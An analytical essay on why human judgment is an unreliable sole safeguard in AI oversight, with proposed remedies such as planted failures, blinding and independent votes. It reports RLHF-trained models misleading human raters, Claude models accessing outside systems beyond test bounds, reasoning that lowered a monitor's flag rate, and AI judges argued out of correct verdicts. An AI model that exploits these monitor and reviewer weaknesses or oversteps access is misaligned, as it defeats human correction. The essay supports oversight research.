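Oversight relies on people's impressions in at least four kinds of work. Raters grade a model's answers for the company that is training it. Safety staff look for bad behaviour in transcripts of what a model wrote and did. Doctors, caseworkers and loan officers sign off on recommendations from automated systems. After a failure, investigators use the records to decide what happened and who should have noticed.

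The amount of material makes careful reading difficult. In 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full time would have needed more than 75 years to spend one minute on each.

### The argument

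1. In these roles, verdicts often rest on impressions.
2. Without feedback, an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.
3. An overseer's stated reasons only partly reveal what drove the verdict, so checking the reasons does not check the verdict.
4. Once people know about a failure, it looks easy to have caught, so the designers of an oversight scheme overrate their overseers.
5. Overseers seldom learn what they missed, and the models they oversee keep changing.

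Therefore, human intuition should not be the sole safeguard.

If the first three premises hold, an organisation can't pick out an overseer's good verdicts by asking how sure the overseer is, or why. If the last two hold, it is also unlikely to discover the bad verdicts later. The argument assumes that a missed error could do serious harm, since low-stakes output such as a restaurant recommendation doesn't need a second safeguard. Even if the argument is right, an unreliable overseer can still be worth having alongside other checks.

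### Who wrote it, and whether it is right

The best reason to doubt the argument is that most of the evidence so far comes from people guessing who or what made something. An overseer usually knows that a machine produced the output and has to decide whether it is correct or safe. A polished paragraph may contain no usable sign of its author, but a programmer can test a program by running it, and a reader can check a quotation by looking it up. Overseers may also be experts with plenty of time.

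So the results on authorship can't simply carry over, and the premises need testing on tasks closer to oversight.

### Raters and a model trained on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its mistakes harder to catch. They used two small models, now long out of date. One, built on Llama-2-7B, read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other, built on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote Python programs.

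The researchers trained the models further using automatic substitutes for human approval. For the passages, they tried one substitute trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and another trained on public votes comparing chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing each program's two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

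35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes for each answer, while students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The share of correct outputs barely rose, but people's verdicts changed a good deal.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
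|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The first row shows that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not merely more lenient (a response bias). If the share of correct answers stayed the same, approval can rise by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6 only if people approved more wrong answers (up 10.8 points) and fewer right ones (down 4.8). The other two rows are less clear.

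The experiment supports the first premise, at least for hurried work. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too much to read carefully in three minutes. The students could check the programs by running them. But after training, the model produced wrong programs that passed every test a student wrote, and its programs were harder to read, which made students more dependent on those tests. So being able to check an answer helps less once training has shaped the model around the checks people tend to make.

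The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Training itself doesn't explain it either, because the models' mistakes misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead. Still, the experiment covered only two tasks and yes-or-no verdicts, and people with more time might have done better.

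### How sure people are of a model's answers

Wen and colleagues' participants also became more confident in wrong answers. But the payment scheme discouraged them from marking 50%, so their ratings can't measure calibration.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured confidence more directly. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, as UC Irvine (2025) reported when the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

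Part of that overconfidence comes from the choice of questions, because hard questions tend to make anyone look overconfident. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM 2 on 50%.

Resolution is more informative. On the measure Högemann and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance, the ratings of people who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but people couldn't get that information from the explanations.

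Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Resolution, which measures how well people's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of the model's confidence. People treated length as a sign of correctness, although it did not predict whether an answer was correct.

Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and they followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so an expert overseer might have overruled it more accurately.

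An overseer's confidence can also come from the system. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI system that stated its confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20% when the system's confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 2% when it didn't. They tended to accept advice given with high confidence even when it was wrong.

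These results support a weaker version of the second premise. Confidence carried some information about whether an answer was right, but too little for an organisation to rely on. Higher confidence did not go with lower accuracy here, although it had for the Czech texts without feedback.

### Predicting where a model will succeed

Before anyone approves a model's answers, someone has to decide what to use the model for, often by trying a few questions and guessing how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

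A more capable model can perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at simpler, single-variable calculus. The first model's user soon learns to ask it only arithmetic questions. But a user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics, and so give it many questions it gets wrong.

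To see how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 judgments covering 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers trained software to predict these revisions and compared the predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. Some of the failures resembled the calculus example. People who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model would get a plain arithmetic sum right, but Llama-2 70B solved the economics problem and got the sum wrong.

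When a mistake was no worse than a missed opportunity, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. When mistakes were so serious that a user would want 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. The two scores mean that people would have given either model's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The gap between the models is only a point or two and is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The better-supported finding is that people had little idea which answers would be wrong.

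### Research that made people surer

Overseers with time and an internet connection ought to do better than this. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people under hurried and unhurried conditions. They were studying scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. Participants knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

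In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and grammar in Lojban, an invented language. People first guessed alone, then questioned a language model and answered again. According to the methods section, the model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, although the introduction to the study mentions GPT-4. When asked the questions directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

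People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This had no clear overall benefit, but it helped when the model's original answer was wrong.

Participants in the study still reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had noticed contradictions in its answers or pieced the right answer together from several questions. This takes skill, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it would not work on a model whose false claims were consistent.

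The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer and argument by the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half the participants also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

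Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. People in a later wave, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, also grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

The research helped somewhat, since confidence rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. But reading a fair sample of evidence fairly should, on average, lower confidence in a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people count support for any part of GPT-4's argument as support for its conclusion.

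Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't isolate it. GPT-4 had probably learned from some of the same kinds of sources participants searched. If those sources were misleading on a question, GPT-4 and a person who had never seen its answer could both get the question wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a large group doing the same research without GPT-4's answers, and only ten people did that.

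Those ten scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else, but their results varied far more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers may have moved the scores of both good and bad researchers towards GPT-4's own 75%. If so, an organisation that shows its best overseers the model's answer before they form their own could lose much of their extra accuracy.

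Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and others found that people working with a language model outperformed either one alone. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Participants overall may have succeeded simply by answering what they knew and leaving the rest to the model, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

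The objection about authorship therefore fails when overseers judge correctness, at least where they lack expertise or time. It is harder to answer when they judge safety, because all these experiments used questions with known answers, and none asked people to decide whether a model was honest or an action dangerous. Such judgments are usually harder to check than trivia answers, so there is little reason to expect people to do better at them, but nobody has shown this directly.

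### Checking the reasons instead

An organisation that can't rely on its overseers' confidence may ask for written reasons, but these can be unreliable too. The raters in Wu's experiment sometimes defended an answer they had rejected, and Zhao and colleagues found only a partial match between the reasons people gave and the factors that predicted their verdicts. A simulated safety audit produced similar evidence.

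Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants image sequences from around railway tracks. Red highlights, which Müller had placed by hand, marked the people an AI system had supposedly found. Participants rated the system's performance and explained their ratings. Müller told them that the system only detected people and could not assess danger. Yet across three experiments, their ratings depended most on where the people in the images stood relative to the tracks.

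A participant who explained a low rating by writing "it missed a man" would have given a true reason. Someone checking the picture would confirm it, but would not learn that the participant would have taken off fewer points if the man had been further from the tracks.

The third premise goes too far in one respect, because some reasons can support a verdict whether or not they caused it. If a reviewer says they rejected a program because it "fails when the list is empty", a colleague can run it on an empty list, and the result counts even if the reviewer actually rejected it for its layout. Checking helps little when the reasons are impressions, such as "the argument seemed thorough".

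The reasons an AI system gives for its actions can also mislead overseers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) said that Claude had treated real systems as part of a simulation because it believed they were. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

By then its researchers had used a method much like Nisbett and Wilson's. They changed the evidence in the record of an incident, reran the model from that point, and checked whether its behaviour changed. Clearer signs that the systems were real made one model, Claude Mythos 5, more likely to say they might be real, but didn't significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that they were real made it mostly stop.

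An automatic monitor had the same weakness. It flagged about 1% of that model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed it. People might be harder to persuade than this monitor, but Anthropic's July account suggests they can make a similar mistake.

### Failures that look easy to catch afterwards

Hindsight bias also appears when people judge fault. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against flooding. About three quarters of those who judged the risk in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify further precautions. Most of those who were told that a flood had happened called the city negligent for not taking them. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

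Experts, too, can judge the same work more harshly after a worse result. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, had 112 anaesthetists review cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent than when it was temporary. This may be outcome bias more than hindsight bias, since the reviewers could have thought the harm equally foreseeable in both versions.

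Part of the premise is that designers then overrate their overseers, which these experiments don't test. Hindsight could have the opposite effect, by making an overseer who missed something look incompetent. But the designer may conclude that a more careful person would have caught the failure, and so replace the overseer and keep the scheme. This is a reasonable conjecture, but there is no direct evidence for it.

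Anthropic's two reviews show how hard it is to judge a missed failure fairly. In July, Anthropic listed several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including reading transcripts more thoroughly. But the earliest incident happened in April, and nobody noticed any of them until Anthropic went looking in July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed either.

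The September review describes an earlier decision that now looks worse than it may have at the time. Anthropic had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that came from imperfect information. Readers who know what followed will struggle not to see the slightly worse test results as a warning.

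The review also reports which safeguards would have caught the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Running each safeguard on the records is better than asking people whether they would have noticed, because a program can't be swayed by an outcome that isn't in its input. But testing on known failures measures only the hit rate, and a judge who calls every text "machine" also catches every machine text. One set of filters would have blocked all three incidents, but it reacted to the tests' opening instructions, which describe an attack exercise. Anthropic doesn't use those filters in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much.

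None of this proves that Anthropic's reviewers had hindsight bias. They knew the outcome in July as well as in September, so learning it can't explain why their view changed. A proper test would mix the same transcripts with harmless ones, give them to reviewers who didn't know how they ended, and count how many the reviewers flagged.

### Misses that nobody reports

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Anyone who might have noticed the problem in January did not learn of it for about seven months, so they could not have improved from the experience in the meantime.

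The fifth premise is less true of ordinary mistakes. A programmer who approves bad code may learn of the mistake within the hour, when the program crashes, and a caseworker's bad decision may be appealed. With such feedback, overseers can become skilled at catching these mistakes. Feedback is scarcest for failures that are rare or leave no obvious trace, which are often the ones that worry people who design oversight.

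Even an overseer who is skilled at judging one model may later face a different one. Anthropic simulated one incident and found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, 31% with Claude Opus 5 and 33% with Claude Mythos 5.1, though the exact rates depend heavily on how the simulation worked. The newer models behaved better, but an overseer who had learned from one model how much to worry would still have been wrong about the next. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a round of training made the same model's errors harder to see.

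### What the law expects of overseers

Some laws nevertheless require a human overseer. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

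Under the original 2024 text, most of these duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether Article 14 already applies to a particular system therefore depends on both the original text and that amendment.

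Knowing that a model can be wrong may not help people much by itself. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was sometimes wrong, and the participants still became more confident in its wrong answers. The rule requiring two people to check a machine's match is more promising, but only if their errors are independent. They may not be, because both people start from the same match.

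In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight assigned to them. Requiring it anyway can do harm, because it makes a faulty or controversial system look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agencies and companies behind the system to the person overseeing it. Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

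Defenders of such laws can reply that a weak check is better than none, which is true if everything else stays the same. Green argues that it often doesn't, because agencies may trust a check that fails and so adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected.

### What people bring that a test does not

Overseers often know things about a case that the system doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, but did better than either when the people alone were better than the AI. People's advantage in general knowledge will shrink as models learn more, but they will still know facts about particular cases that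 the model doesn't, such as that a student was in hospital last week, unless someone tells the model.

People also have to decide what counts as a failure. Müller's participants disobeyed their instructions when they marked the system down for failing to detect people near the tracks. But a railway should care more about those people, and an audit that counts every miss equally ignores this. We can't use an accuracy test to determine how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. This is a stronger argument for relying on human values than for relying on people's quick verdicts, because a railway could decide in advance how to weight the misses and write the weights down.

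Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. Someone who is refused a loan can ask a loan officer to explain and reconsider the decision, and a named person who signs off may take more care. But it is unfair to hold overseers responsible for failures they had no real chance of catching, and those failures will look easy to catch in hindsight. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

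## How an oversight scheme can use human judgment safely

An organisation is less likely to blame its overseers unfairly if it knows, before anything goes wrong, how many failures they usually catch. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" to mean arrangements that look like human control but leave the reviewer unable to judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need. Several remedies can help, and most are cheap, but each deals with only some of the faults in human judgment, so a scheme needs more than one.

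### Recording the verdict before the answer

People who know how a case ended tend to misremember what they thought beforehand. An overseer should therefore record a verdict, a confidence and a reason before learning the outcome or reading a colleague's opinion. The confidence should be a probability, so the organisation can later compare it with how often the overseer was right. After an incident, investigators can read the record instead of relying on memory.

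The record should also show what help the overseer had from AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people tried to remember whether ideas and the text elaborating them had come from themselves or from an AI system. When the idea and the text came from the same source, people's confidence about where the idea came from correlated modestly with whether they were right (about 0.23). When the two came from different sources, there was almost no correlation. An overseer who writes an assessment with a chatbot may therefore not know, a month later, whether the judgment was their own or the chatbot's.

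The record should also include when each event happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an automatic monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Without the times, an investigator might conclude that nobody had noticed the problem, when nearly all the delay came after someone had started reviewing it.

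Recording a verdict doesn't improve it, and a reason typed in advance can still be a confabulation. Overseers who expect investigators to read their records may also protect themselves by reporting 50% confidence in every verdict. This would at least be visible, because their confidence would be the same whether they were right or wrong.

### Hiding outcomes and labels

Outcomes and labels can change how people see the same material, so reviewers should work without them where possible. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) hid the chatbots' names in *Plausibility as Failure*, a study of how people judge answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat. One researcher collected the answers and removed the names before three evaluators assessed them. Two analysts then looked for patterns in what the evaluators had noticed and missed.

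The analysts assessed every answer themselves before reading the evaluators' comments, which Oliveira and colleagues say was to guard against hindsight bias. An analyst who first read an evaluator's comment that a cited source was fake might have felt that anyone would have spotted it. With their own assessments already made, the analysts could check whether they had spotted it themselves.

The blinding was incomplete, however, because the analysts had also written the questions. In the last round, the questions were about things that did not exist, such as a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", which LeChat described as real. The analysts already knew the charter was invented, so the curse of knowledge could still have made the evaluators' task look easier than it was. The study also had no comparison group of analysts who read the comments first, so it illustrates the method but does not measure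 its benefit.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) used blinding on a larger scale. Three experts judged the output of 280 runs of AI-assisted social science without knowing how the researchers had configured each run. Their agreement was fairly high (average kappa 0.67), but reviewers can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

Blinding suits audits and incident reviews better than live monitoring, where an overseer may need to know which model is acting and what it has done recently. Blinding can also fail if reviewers guess the hidden label from the style of the text.

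### Planting failures and counting the catches

Overseers seldom hear about the failures they miss, but an organisation can test them by planting failures it knows about. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images and records how often the screeners notice them. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows.

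Pistillo and colleagues propose the same kind of test for AI companies, using flaws such as a code change with a hidden backdoor. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way. As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

Suppose a company plants 20 failures in an overseer's usual work and the overseer catches 12. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%, so the company can't tell whether this overseer misses most failures or catches three quarters of them. If the overseer catches 120 out of 200, the rate is still 60%, but the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%, which is about a third as wide.

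The company also has to count false alarms. An overseer who catches 60% of failures and flags 10% of harmless items has a d′ of about 1.5. If the overseer still caught 60% of failures but flagged half the harmless items, d′ would be about 0.25, which is close to guessing.

Planting more failures doesn't help if they are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose the overseer catches 70% of obvious failures and 20% of subtle ones. If 160 of the 200 planted failures are obvious, the overseer catches 112 of those and 8 of the 40 subtle ones, which gives the 60% above. But if only one in five real failures is obvious, the true catch rate is 30%. That is well outside the interval of 53% to 67%, and planting 2,000 more easy cases would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true rate. The failures the company invents are likely to be kinds it has already thought of.

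Overseers may also try harder during a test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. How often failures are planted can matter too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers sometimes planted one wrong figure in financial summaries, and an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked more when they told it that errors were more common. If people do the same, an overseer who finds a planted failure every day will read more carefully than one who meets a real failure once a year.

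It also matters where the company plants the failures. Suppose it scatters 200 across everything its AI agents do, automatic monitors pass 100 of them to human reviewers, and the reviewers catch 60. The reviewers catch 60% of the failures they see, but the whole scheme catches only 30%. According to Pistillo and colleagues, monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 after further automatic filtering. Better human reviewers would add little to such a scheme if the filter discarded the transcripts that mattered.

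### Prompt feedback

Planted cases also allow feedback, because the organisation knows the right answers and can reveal them immediately. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, feedback helped the Czech participants partly unlearn their mistaken rule about readability.

Telling people how well calibrated they are doesn't always help. In *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 159 people made 20 income predictions and were told whether their answers were right and whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. People who then made 20 more predictions without AI help were neither more accurate nor better calibrated. In an earlier group of 128 people, 91% had been overconfident, so there was much room to improve. Telling people that they are overconfident may be less useful than showing them which cue misled them.

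Feedback also reveals which cases were planted, so overseers may learn to recognise the tests instead of real failures. To guard against this, an organisation can use some planted cases to teach overseers and others, made by different people, to test them. It should reveal the answers to the test cases only after the test is over.

### Considering the opposite

Before approving something, an overseer can write down the best reason to reject it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias and the feeling that an outcome was inevitable. Reviews of hindsight bias differ on how well such remedies work. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but did not clearly help overall.

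Considering the opposite can correct mistakes without improving overall accuracy. Suppose 80 of an overseer's 100 verdicts are right, and after the exercise the overseer reverses 10% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The overseer has then corrected two mistakes and made four new ones. The exercise is therefore most useful for verdicts that are likely to be wrong, or where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. An overseer might use it only before approvals, since wrongly approving a dangerous action usually does more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one.

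### Independent votes

Several overseers can catch failures that one alone would miss, but the benefit depends on how the organisation combines their votes. Suppose three overseers each catch 60% of failures and flag 10% of harmless items, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer working alone | 60% | 10% |
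| At least two of three agree | 65% | 3% |
| Any one of three objects | 94% | 27% |

A majority vote mostly reduces false alarms. If misses are the main worry, one objection should be enough to trigger a closer look, but the organisation then has to deal with many more false alarms.

The figures in the table are too optimistic if the overseers use the same cues. In the extreme case, all three miss the same failures, and the catch rate is 60% under every rule. Planted cases can reveal this overlap. If two overseers each miss 40% of failures independently, about 16% should get past both. If 30% get past both, the overseers tend to miss the same failures, and the organisation would do better to replace one of them with someone who looks for different things. Overseers should also vote before they talk, since one confident colleague can sway the others. The organisation should track each overseer's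 results as well, because a majority vote hid one expert's collapse in accuracy in Russell and colleagues' study.

### Allowing "unsure"

If overseers must choose an answer even when they are guessing, other people may mistake their guesses for knowledge. Allowing "unsure" avoids this, provided that overseers can tell when they are guessing. The Czech participants without feedback could not, and a judge who is most confident when wrong will answer "unsure" on items they would have judged correctly.

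Someone also has to review the uncertain cases. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if one incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read only about 50 a week, clearing them could take years. An overseer under pressure could also answer "unsure" to avoid responsibility. The organisation should therefore record how often each overseer answers "unsure", and count that answer as a catch only if it leads to a second review that finds the failure.

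### Testing a stated reason

Suppose an overseer flags a transcript and says that the AI agent looked dangerous because it deleted a log file. This reason is a hypothesis about what influenced the overseer's judgment. The organisation can test it by showing the overseer new transcripts with and without such a deletion. To test whether deleting logs is also a valid sign of danger, the organisation needs transcripts whose outcomes are known.

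Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran a test of this kind on AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes said that a person must have written a text because a date in it showed it predated language models. The researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026. Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its 190 verdicts about who wrote the prose and at most four about who supplied the ideas, about as many as changed when it was asked the same question twice.

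The dates therefore had little effect on its verdicts, although the documents may have contained other signs of their age. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, changed 30 verdicts about ideas, 29 of them to "AI". Only a comparison with the verdicts showed how far to believe the stated reason, as with GPT-5's explanations, which often got a cue backwards.

Such tests work only for cues that someone can change without changing the rest of the item. They also need many verdicts, so an organisation will probably have to save them for the reasons its overseers give most often.

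### Handing the judging to machines

If people are this hard to calibrate, a company might have AI models judge instead. The case for this is strong when the task is to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave AI models one text at a time, without web access or samples of anyone's writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right about the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

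The researchers also asked models to name the author of a text, and the models stated their confidence in each answer. Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviewers' names had never been public. The table gives results for a different set of texts, made up of stories, research papers, Reddit comments and published peer reviews.

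| Model | Authors named correctly | Average stated confidence | Correct when confidence was 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 42.8% | 7.4% |

The two Claude models understated their confidence and the other four overstated it, DeepSeek by 37 points. Fable 5.2 was badly calibrated but had excellent resolution. Its stated confidence was 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and it was right about 87% of those and roughly 7% of the rest. A user who knew this could treat a stated 25% from Fable 5.2 as strong evidence. The same figure from DeepSeek would be very weak evidence, so an organisation that changes its machine judge has to measure calibration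 again. It has to do so on the task the judge will perform, because a model's confidence may be a good guide to whether it has recognised an author but not to whether it has misjudged a dangerous action.

Machine judges can also change correct verdicts when challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as judging whether a text was safe, toxic or AI-written. Trivial changes to the question altered 2% to 9% of a model's verdicts. Scripted objections altered 25% to 71%, and another AI model that adapted its arguments over ten turns altered 62% to 91%.

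When the right answer was known, the judges mostly changed from right to wrong. The most effective way to open the argument was to claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. Still, a company should not let an AI system argue with the model that is judging it.

The study also found a simple warning sign. When the nine models disagreed about an item before any pressure was applied, their verdicts on it were more likely to change later. A company could have several models read everything and send people the items they disagree about. This would miss errors that all the models share, and Desai and colleagues found that different models largely cite the same evidence when they explain who wrote a text. People should therefore also read a random sample of the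 items the models agree on, with some planted failures among them.

### What AI support does to people's own confidence

In many schemes, a person will decide with help from an AI system, which can make the person's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help. Those who worked without help were the best calibrated. People became overconfident when the AI supported their judgment, but underconfident when it supported both their judgment and their memory. An organisation therefore can't correct for AI support by subtracting a fixed number of points from everyone's confidence.

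Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered them plans written by GPT-4. The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each plan. People who chose to use the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to overlook the missing step. In a second experiment, giving the advice to randomly chosen participants raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves.

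Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer may not stop them from relying on it too much. Cau and Spano had some participants make each income prediction alone, then gave them the chance to revise it after seeing the AI's prediction and confidence. The participants' accuracy and calibration improved because they agreed excessively with the AI, in both their answers and their confidence. The improvement would probably disappear if the AI became less accurate. The unaided answer is still worth saving, because it shows what the person would have decided alone.

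Not every study has found harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people who had worked with or without AI help and found no significant difference in how well they predicted their own test scores. On a measure of how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, the group without AI scored 0.75 and the group with AI alone scored 0.70. That difference was not significant either, but each average covers only about 80 people, so the study could easily have missed a real gap of 0.1. Until the evidence is clearer, an organisation should test its overseers with the same AI support they use at work.

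### What a scheme should publish

A company that says "a human reviews every decision" has given no evidence that the review works. It should publish how often its overseers miss failures and how often they flag harmless items, with the number of cases behind each figure. It should report these error rates separately for each type of failure, since an overseer may be good at spotting leaked passwords but poor at spotting sabotaged experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI companies. Researchers would instruct an AI system to sabotage work, then report the share of its attempts that the company detects, overall and for each kind of task.

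Estimating a separate catch rate for each type of failure takes more planted cases. If a company divides 200 planted failures equally among five types, an overseer who catches 24 of the 40 in one type has a catch rate of 60%, with a confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The company should also publish how many planted failures got past the whole scheme, including its automatic monitors, and how it chose the planted failures, so that outsiders can judge whether they were too easy. It can do this without publishing the cases, so they stay usable for later tests.

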